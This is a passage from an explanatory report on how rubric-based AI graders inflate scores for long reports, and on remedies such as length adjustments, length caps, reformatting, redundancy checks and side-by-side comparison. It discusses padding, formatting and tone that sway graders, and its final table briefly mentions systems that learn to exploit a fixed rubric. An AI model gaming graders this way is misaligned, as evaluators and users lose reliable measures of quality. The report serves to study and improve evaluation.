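- Precision is 1 if the answer is no longer than its allowance. Otherwise, it is the allowance divided by the length.
- The score is (26 × precision × recall) ÷ (25 × precision + recall), which gives recall much more weight than precision.

Suppose there are five vital nuggets, and an answer contains four of them plus two non-vital ones. Its recall is 0.8 and its allowance is 600 characters. The table shows how the score changes if the writer adds text that contains no new nuggets.

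| Length in characters | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| 6,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |

Doubling the length lowers the score by only about two points out of 100, and an answer ten times too long keeps most of its score. The formula could penalize length more heavily by giving precision more weight.

For reports, the main advantage of an allowance per fact is that the deduction depends on what the extra text contains. If two reports each have 30,000 characters, but one has 50 relevant facts and the other has 20, the HealthBench Professional rule would deduct 82 points from both. With an allowance of 600 characters per relevant fact (an invented figure that leaves room for explanation), the first would have a precision of 1 and the second 0.4.

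This method needs a much fuller list of relevant facts than a rubric usually provides, including facts that are useful but not required. Otherwise, a report that includes something important the rubric's writers didn't think of will lose points for the space it takes. The method also favors dense lists of facts over analysis. A page that explains why one bus suits the council's hilly routes might contain only two countable facts, yet be the most useful page in the report. The precision measure that Ryu and colleagues used in training avoids part of this problem by scoring whether each sentence is necessary and correct, but it depends on a grader's judgment of what is necessary.

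### When the task needs the length

The main objection to length adjustments is that they also penalize length that the task requires. A per-character deduction lowers the score as much for 1,000 characters of needed evidence as for 1,000 characters of padding, and it could push developers towards systems that leave out necessary material.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, raise this concern about HealthBench Professional. They work for TietAI, whose clinical system they tested on the benchmark. Answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, which they attribute to missing required content. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The answers were to different questions, so some of the short ones may have scored badly for other reasons, such as wrongly refusing to answer.

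Their results also show how a developer can gain from the adjustment. After they told the system to write shorter answers, the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627, a gain well within the margin of error. If both scores include the adjustment, as the paper's account implies, the smaller deduction added about 0.047, so the unadjusted score must have fallen by about 0.036, even though the instructions said to cut verbosity and never content. Whether the shorter answers are better depends on whether clinicians would miss what the system left out, which the scores don't measure.

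One reply is that useful text can gain more points than the length adjustment deducts. In the council's rubric, the winter range is worth 4 of the 15 points, or about 27 out of 100. Even with a deduction of 2.94 points per 1,000 characters, a report could use 9,000 characters to cover it and still gain points overall. OpenAI and Zhao and colleagues based their coefficients on what models typically gain from writing more, so the adjustment favors text that gains more points per character than a model's usual elaboration. This reply is weaker for rubrics with many small criteria, and it fails when the needed text meets no criterion, such as a clear explanation that the rubric's writers took for granted.

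Another option is to set the reference length by task, so that an answer that needs to be long doesn't start with a deduction. Zhao and colleagues do this in a limited way, setting one reference length for each kind of scenario from the median length of current systems' answers. If most systems write too much, that median will be too long, and an answer of that length will lose no points. Basing the reference length on what readers need would avoid this, but someone would have to establish that length for each task.

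Benchmark developers can also publish the unadjusted score, average length and adjusted score together, as OpenAI does. Readers who think the coefficient is too large or too small can then apply a different one. For example, a slightly smaller coefficient would put Claude Opus 5 back ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

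## Reformatting, length budgets and stricter rubrics

Developers can also try to prevent score inflation by reformatting reports, limiting their length, or changing the rubric and how graders apply it. A brief literature search found no experiment that applied any of these remedies to long reports and measured how much inflation remained. The closest was a test in which side-by-side comparison helped a grader notice real changes in quality. Older research suggests that comparison also makes graders more sensitive to superficial changes.

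### Reformatting before grading

The simplest way to reformat a report is to have a program delete the markup, such as asterisks, number signs and table borders, so that the grader sees plain text. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time. Four of the five graders that Soumik tested preferred an answer in Markdown to the same answer in plain prose, and stripping the markup would remove most of the difference between those versions.

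Stripping also removes formatting that helps. Suppose the council's bus report has a small table of prices and winter ranges. Without its layout, the table becomes a string such as "Price Winter range Electric 450,000 190 Diesel 250,000 600", and a grader may not be able to tell which number is which. A more careful program would turn each row into a labeled line, such as "Electric bus: price 450,000 euros, winter range 190 km". The report would still lose the rubric point for setting out the options in a table. Developers could avoid that by grading facts, errors and relevance on the plain version and presentation on the original, but this would require a second grading pass.

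A more thorough approach is to have a language model rewrite every report in one style, which evens out tone and sentence structure as well as layout. But the rewriting can also change the content. The model might turn "may last 15 years" into "will last 15 years", drop a caveat or fix a contradiction, and the score would then partly reflect the model's changes.

Rewriting models don't reliably follow instructions. When Soumik had a model expand answers, some came out shorter. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the rewritten research papers below the originals, although the rewriter was told to keep the claims and numbers. Reformatting may also affect human graders, as Hwang and colleagues suspected it did with Elicit.

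The search found only one direct test of rewriting, and it concerns mathematics. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high school exam answers and had models grade them using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by two points or more on 28.7% of the students' answers, compared with 12.8% of model-written answers to the same problems. One possible explanation was that students present their work less tidily.

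To check this, the researchers took 72 answers that the grader had misjudged by at least two points, rewrote them in a standard format with the reasoning unchanged, and graded them again. The grader was still wrong by at least two points on 64 of them (88.9%) and matched the expert's score on only two.

When Mao and colleagues sorted 64 of the grader's large errors by cause, 41% concerned how heavily to penalize a mistake, and only 28% involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. Style was therefore not the main cause. A tidier layout wouldn't fix the penalty errors, such as when the grader gave partial credit for the steps after a miscalculation and the marking scheme gave none.

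Even the eight answers that improved may not show a benefit from rewriting. The researchers chose answers that the grader had badly misjudged, and some of those would probably get a better score if regraded unchanged. The test also left out answers that the grader had scored correctly, so it can't show how often rewriting makes a correct score wrong.

Reformatting may still correct a preference for Markdown, since that is a different problem from following a student's unusual reasoning. But the result suggests checking whether style caused the errors before rewriting thousands of reports.

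### A length cap on a benchmark that penalizes length

A length budget sets a limit before the report is written, so a system has to choose what to leave out. Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied one at two stages of TietAI's clinical system. The component that writes the answer has a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and a second component trims the body of the answer to 3,000. The instructions list what can be cut, such as filler, introductory remarks and headings above a single sentence, and what must stay, such as drug doses, time windows and warning signs.

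As the previous section described, the average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters and the HealthBench Professional score rose from 0.617 to 0.627, a gain that apparently came entirely from the benchmark's smaller deduction for length. GPT-5.4 was the grader. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the score fell from 0.677 to 0.659. (A footnote in the paper reverses these two figures, but its tables show the fall.)

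The experiment is weak evidence that the shorter answers were better. Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the cap removed no content the rubric required, because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. But an answer can lose a required fact and still score above zero, and a smaller length deduction could by itself lift a few answers above zero.

### Fixed limits for every system

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has given all systems the same length limit in its report-writing tasks. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024), which describes the evaluation method behind those tasks, suggests a limit to encourage succinct writing.

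*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these tasks, which limited reports to 2,000 characters, or about 300 words. For each request, assessors wrote roughly 14 questions that a good report should answer. The scoring gave no extra credit for answering the same question twice and did not penalize other information that the report's sources supported.

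The organizers allowed extra information because assessors can't foresee every important fact. Depending on the language of the sources, assessors found an average of 0.6 to 1.9 crucial facts per report that their own questions had missed. Under such a rule, the length limit acts as a penalty for irrelevant sentences, because they take up space that answers could have used.

The following year's task set two limits, 2,000 and 10,000 characters, for the same 61 requests. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) report scores from an automatic grader that measured coverage (the share of expected facts that a report contained and correctly cited) and support (the share of sentences that their citations backed up). The ranking combined both measures. The table shows two of the systems.

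| System | Limit | Coverage | Support | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' baseline | 2,000 | 50% | 77% | 2nd |
| Organizers' baseline | 10,000 | 50% | 77% | 29th |
| A system using GPT-5 | 2,000 | 50% | 66% | 17th (tied) |
| A system using GPT-5 | 10,000 | 64% | 81% | 1st |

The baseline averaged 1,319 characters under both limits. Its scores hardly changed, but it fell 27 places because other systems used the extra room to cover more. Much of their gain looks deserved, since the assessors wanted the facts they added. Developers can therefore use rankings under a length limit to compare how well systems use a given amount of space, but not to judge which system is better in general.

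Across all the systems, the rank correlation between the two limits was 0.60 (Kendall's τ), which means about 80% of pairs of systems kept the same order. Some of the changes in order may be grading errors. On the short reports, the automatic grader's ranking correlated with the human assessors' ranking at only 0.62. People didn't grade the long reports, because it would have cost too much.

A limit also doesn't make reports equally long. Under the 10,000-character limit, teams' average lengths ranged from about 1,100 to 11,700 characters. The organizers found that most systems exceeded the limits at least some of the time, and they cut off reports at the limit before grading. One team's reports averaged about 10,700 characters under both limits, so the shorter limit removed about four-fifths of the text. Truncation is easy to apply, but it removes the recommendation from an overlong report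 that puts it at the end.

Neither task compared limited reports with unlimited ones, so we can't tell from these tasks how many undeserved points a length limit prevents. A limit can also be too short. In 300 words, the bus report could give prices and winter ranges but would have little room for the experience of similar towns. The council should base the limit, like a reference length, on what its members need to know.

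### Stricter criteria

One way to make a rubric stricter is to stop giving credit for partial matches. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes a measure that gives a response credit only for the essential facts it fully states. This prevents a long report from gaining points for partly stated facts, but it still doesn't penalize extra text.

Absence criteria, which deduct points for false claims, digressions and repetition, can reduce the advantage of a long report if the grader applies them to each occurrence. A single deduction hardly makes a difference, as the earlier calculation showed. In the bus rubric, the grader would deduct 2 points for each irrelevant section, so a report with a four-page section on the tram and a three-page section on the town's railway station would lose 4 points.

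The best evidence for this approach is the medical training experiment by Ryu and colleagues. Scoring precision as well as coverage led to shorter answers that judges preferred. Nobody appears to have added absence criteria to an existing report rubric and regraded the same reports.

Such criteria are only as good as the grader's ability to find faults, and Li and colleagues found that this ability is limited when the grader checks everything at once. A deduction for irrelevance can also lower a report's score for including a useful fact that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate, and the NeuCLIR results suggest that this would happen regularly. It is safer to define irrelevant material as whatever doesn't serve the reader's purpose, such as details that wouldn't help the council choose between buses, than to treat everything outside the rubric as padding.

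Asking the grader to be more careful doesn't reliably make its scores more accurate. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to verify an answer before scoring it, the share of student answers it misjudged by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

### Scoring repetition separately

Repetition is the easiest kind of padding to define, so a grader can check for it without knowing the subject. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) split each report into paragraphs and had GPT-4o score pairs of them from 0 to 4, where 4 meant no overlap. The report's score was the average across pairs. They left out the first and last paragraphs because introductions and conclusions normally repeat some material.

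The researchers tested the method on 120 reports that three experts had also scored. The model's redundancy scores differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.31 points, compared with 0.72 for general quality. These figures probably overstate the agreement on new reports, because the researchers had adjusted the prompts to fit the experts' scores for these 120 reports.

They then graded 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. All the scores in the table are out of 4.

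| System | Average length in tokens | Comprehensiveness | Clarity | Freedom from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.16 | 3.46 | 3.71 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.80 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.57 | 3.43 | 3.52 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.65 | 3.50 | 3.15 |

The longest reports had the most repetition and the shortest had the least. Gemini's reports also had the highest clarity score, even though the definition of clarity includes avoiding redundancy. This supports the researchers' view that a grader reading a whole report tends to miss repetition, and that a separate check for it is worthwhile.

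Averaging over all pairs makes the check far too lenient, however. A 20-paragraph report made of ten paragraphs, each printed twice, has 190 pairs, of which only ten are duplicates. If those score 0 and the others score 4, the average is 3.79, which is better than any of the four systems scored. A 40-paragraph report with every paragraph printed twice would average 3.90. The check also covers at most 30 pairs per report to limit the cost, which is only 16% of the pairs in the shorter example.

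A better rule would score each paragraph by its greatest overlap with any earlier paragraph. Both of these reports would then score 2.0, because half of the text is repetition. No version of the check would catch the history of the tram, because a digression can be irrelevant without repeating anything.

### Comparing reports side by side

A grader that scores reports separately may give two of them the same mark even though one is clearly better. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by combining separate scoring with direct comparison. Its benchmark has 40 research tasks and 1,099 criteria. The grader applies 776 of these to one report at a time, mostly to check whether the report does what the user asked. It uses the other 323 to compare two reports, mostly on reasoning, synthesis and readability. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the reports.

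To test the method, the researchers wrote three revisions of one report per task: one better than the original, one worse and one of equal quality. The revisions kept the facts and topics and mainly changed the analysis, the wording of claims and the presentation. Human reviewers approved the revision plans and confirmed that each finished revision was better, worse or equal as intended.

A method labels a revision as better if its score exceeds the original's by more than a set threshold, worse if it falls short by more than that, and equal otherwise. The researchers summarized the results with macro-F1, which they calculated in three steps:

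1. For each label, precision is the share of revisions given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of revisions deserving the label that receive it.
2. The F1 score for the label is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.
3. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so each label counts equally.

For example, the combined method correctly labeled 32 of the 40 improvements as better, a recall of 80%. If it had labeled 50 revisions as better in total, its precision would be 64% and its F1 score for that label would be 71%. Random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 33%.

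| Method | Improvements recognized | Declines recognized | Equal revisions recognized | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring and comparison combined | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 | 64.2% |
| Separate scoring on the same criteria | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 | 37.8% |
| Scoring against a reference report | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 | 40.8% |
| Rubrics from the original benchmarks | 21 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 6 of 39 | 34.1% |

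The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same grader and cover the same criteria. Separate scoring did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers chose each method's threshold to give the best result on these same revisions, so all four figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

The combined method's advantage comes mostly from recognizing improvements. It missed more than half of the declines, which matter most for score inflation because the concern is that a report can get worse without losing points. It did much better than separate scoring on revisions that targeted readability (21 of 25 judged correctly, compared with 6) but not on revisions that targeted evidence (8 of 18, compared with 9). None of the revisions tested padding or extra formatting in isolation.

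Wu and colleagues also compared the method with one reviewer's preferences on 80 pairs of reports. It agreed with the reviewer on 86% of pairs, while the original benchmarks' rubrics agreed on 64%. But a grader that was shown both reports and asked for a judgment, without the elaborate criteria, agreed on 84%, so the criteria added little on this test.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that graders favored wordy answers and an authoritative tone more strongly when comparing answers side by side than when scoring them separately. Tripathi and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant features changed verdicts more often in comparisons. When two responses were equal in quality, graders seldom called a tie.

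These findings are compatible with the *CompareDR* results. Putting two reports side by side makes every difference easier to see, whether a better argument or a more confident tone. Whether comparison improves grading on balance depends on which kind of difference is more common among the reports. Jeong and colleagues propose that the grader assess each response separately before comparing them, which reduced biased preferences on a test designed to provoke them.

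Comparing reports in pairs also takes a lot of computation. Nine systems make 36 pairs per task, and the main *CompareDR* evaluation needed 23,256 comparisons. Comparing a new system with only two existing ones on each task, instead of six, would use 64% fewer tokens, with an average error of about 0.3 points out of 100. The order of the reports can also affect the verdict. In a small trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed its verdict on readability 20 times when the reports switched places, each time favoring whichever report came first.

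Comparing two reports shows which is better but not whether either is good enough, so essential facts still need separate checks. For example, a council choosing between two bus reports needs to know whether the better one gives the correct winter range.

### Remedies by problem and evidence

The table also includes remedies from earlier sections, such as correcting scores for length and varying the rubric during training.

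| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping markup | Graders that favor Markdown | Weak: the preference is well documented in short answers, but there is no test of the remedy on rubric scores | Loses useful tables and headings |
| Rewriting in one style | Graders that react to tone or layout | Weak: one test, on mathematics answers, with little improvement | May change the content |
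| Length limit | Points gained by writing more | Limited: TREC has used limits for reports, but without an unlimited comparison | May cut needed material |
| Absence criteria applied to each fault | Rubrics that ignore errors and digressions | Moderate for training on medical answers, untested on finished reports | Relies on the grader to find every fault |
| Separate redundancy score | Repetition | Limited: close to expert scores on 120 reports, but averaging hides repetition | Misses padding that isn't repetitive |
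| Side-by-side comparison | Quality differences that separate scores miss | Moderate for recognizing improvements, with evidence that it strengthens some biases | Expensive, and gives no absolute standard |
| Prompts that warn about bias or style | Graders that react to surface features | Mixed: results vary by grader and task | May increase a different bias |
| Correcting scores for length | Points gained by writing more | Moderate for short answers, unusable for long reports without new data | Also penalizes useful length |
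| Leaving out random criteria in training | Systems that learn to exploit a fixed rubric | Limited: slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it | Doesn't add missing criteria |
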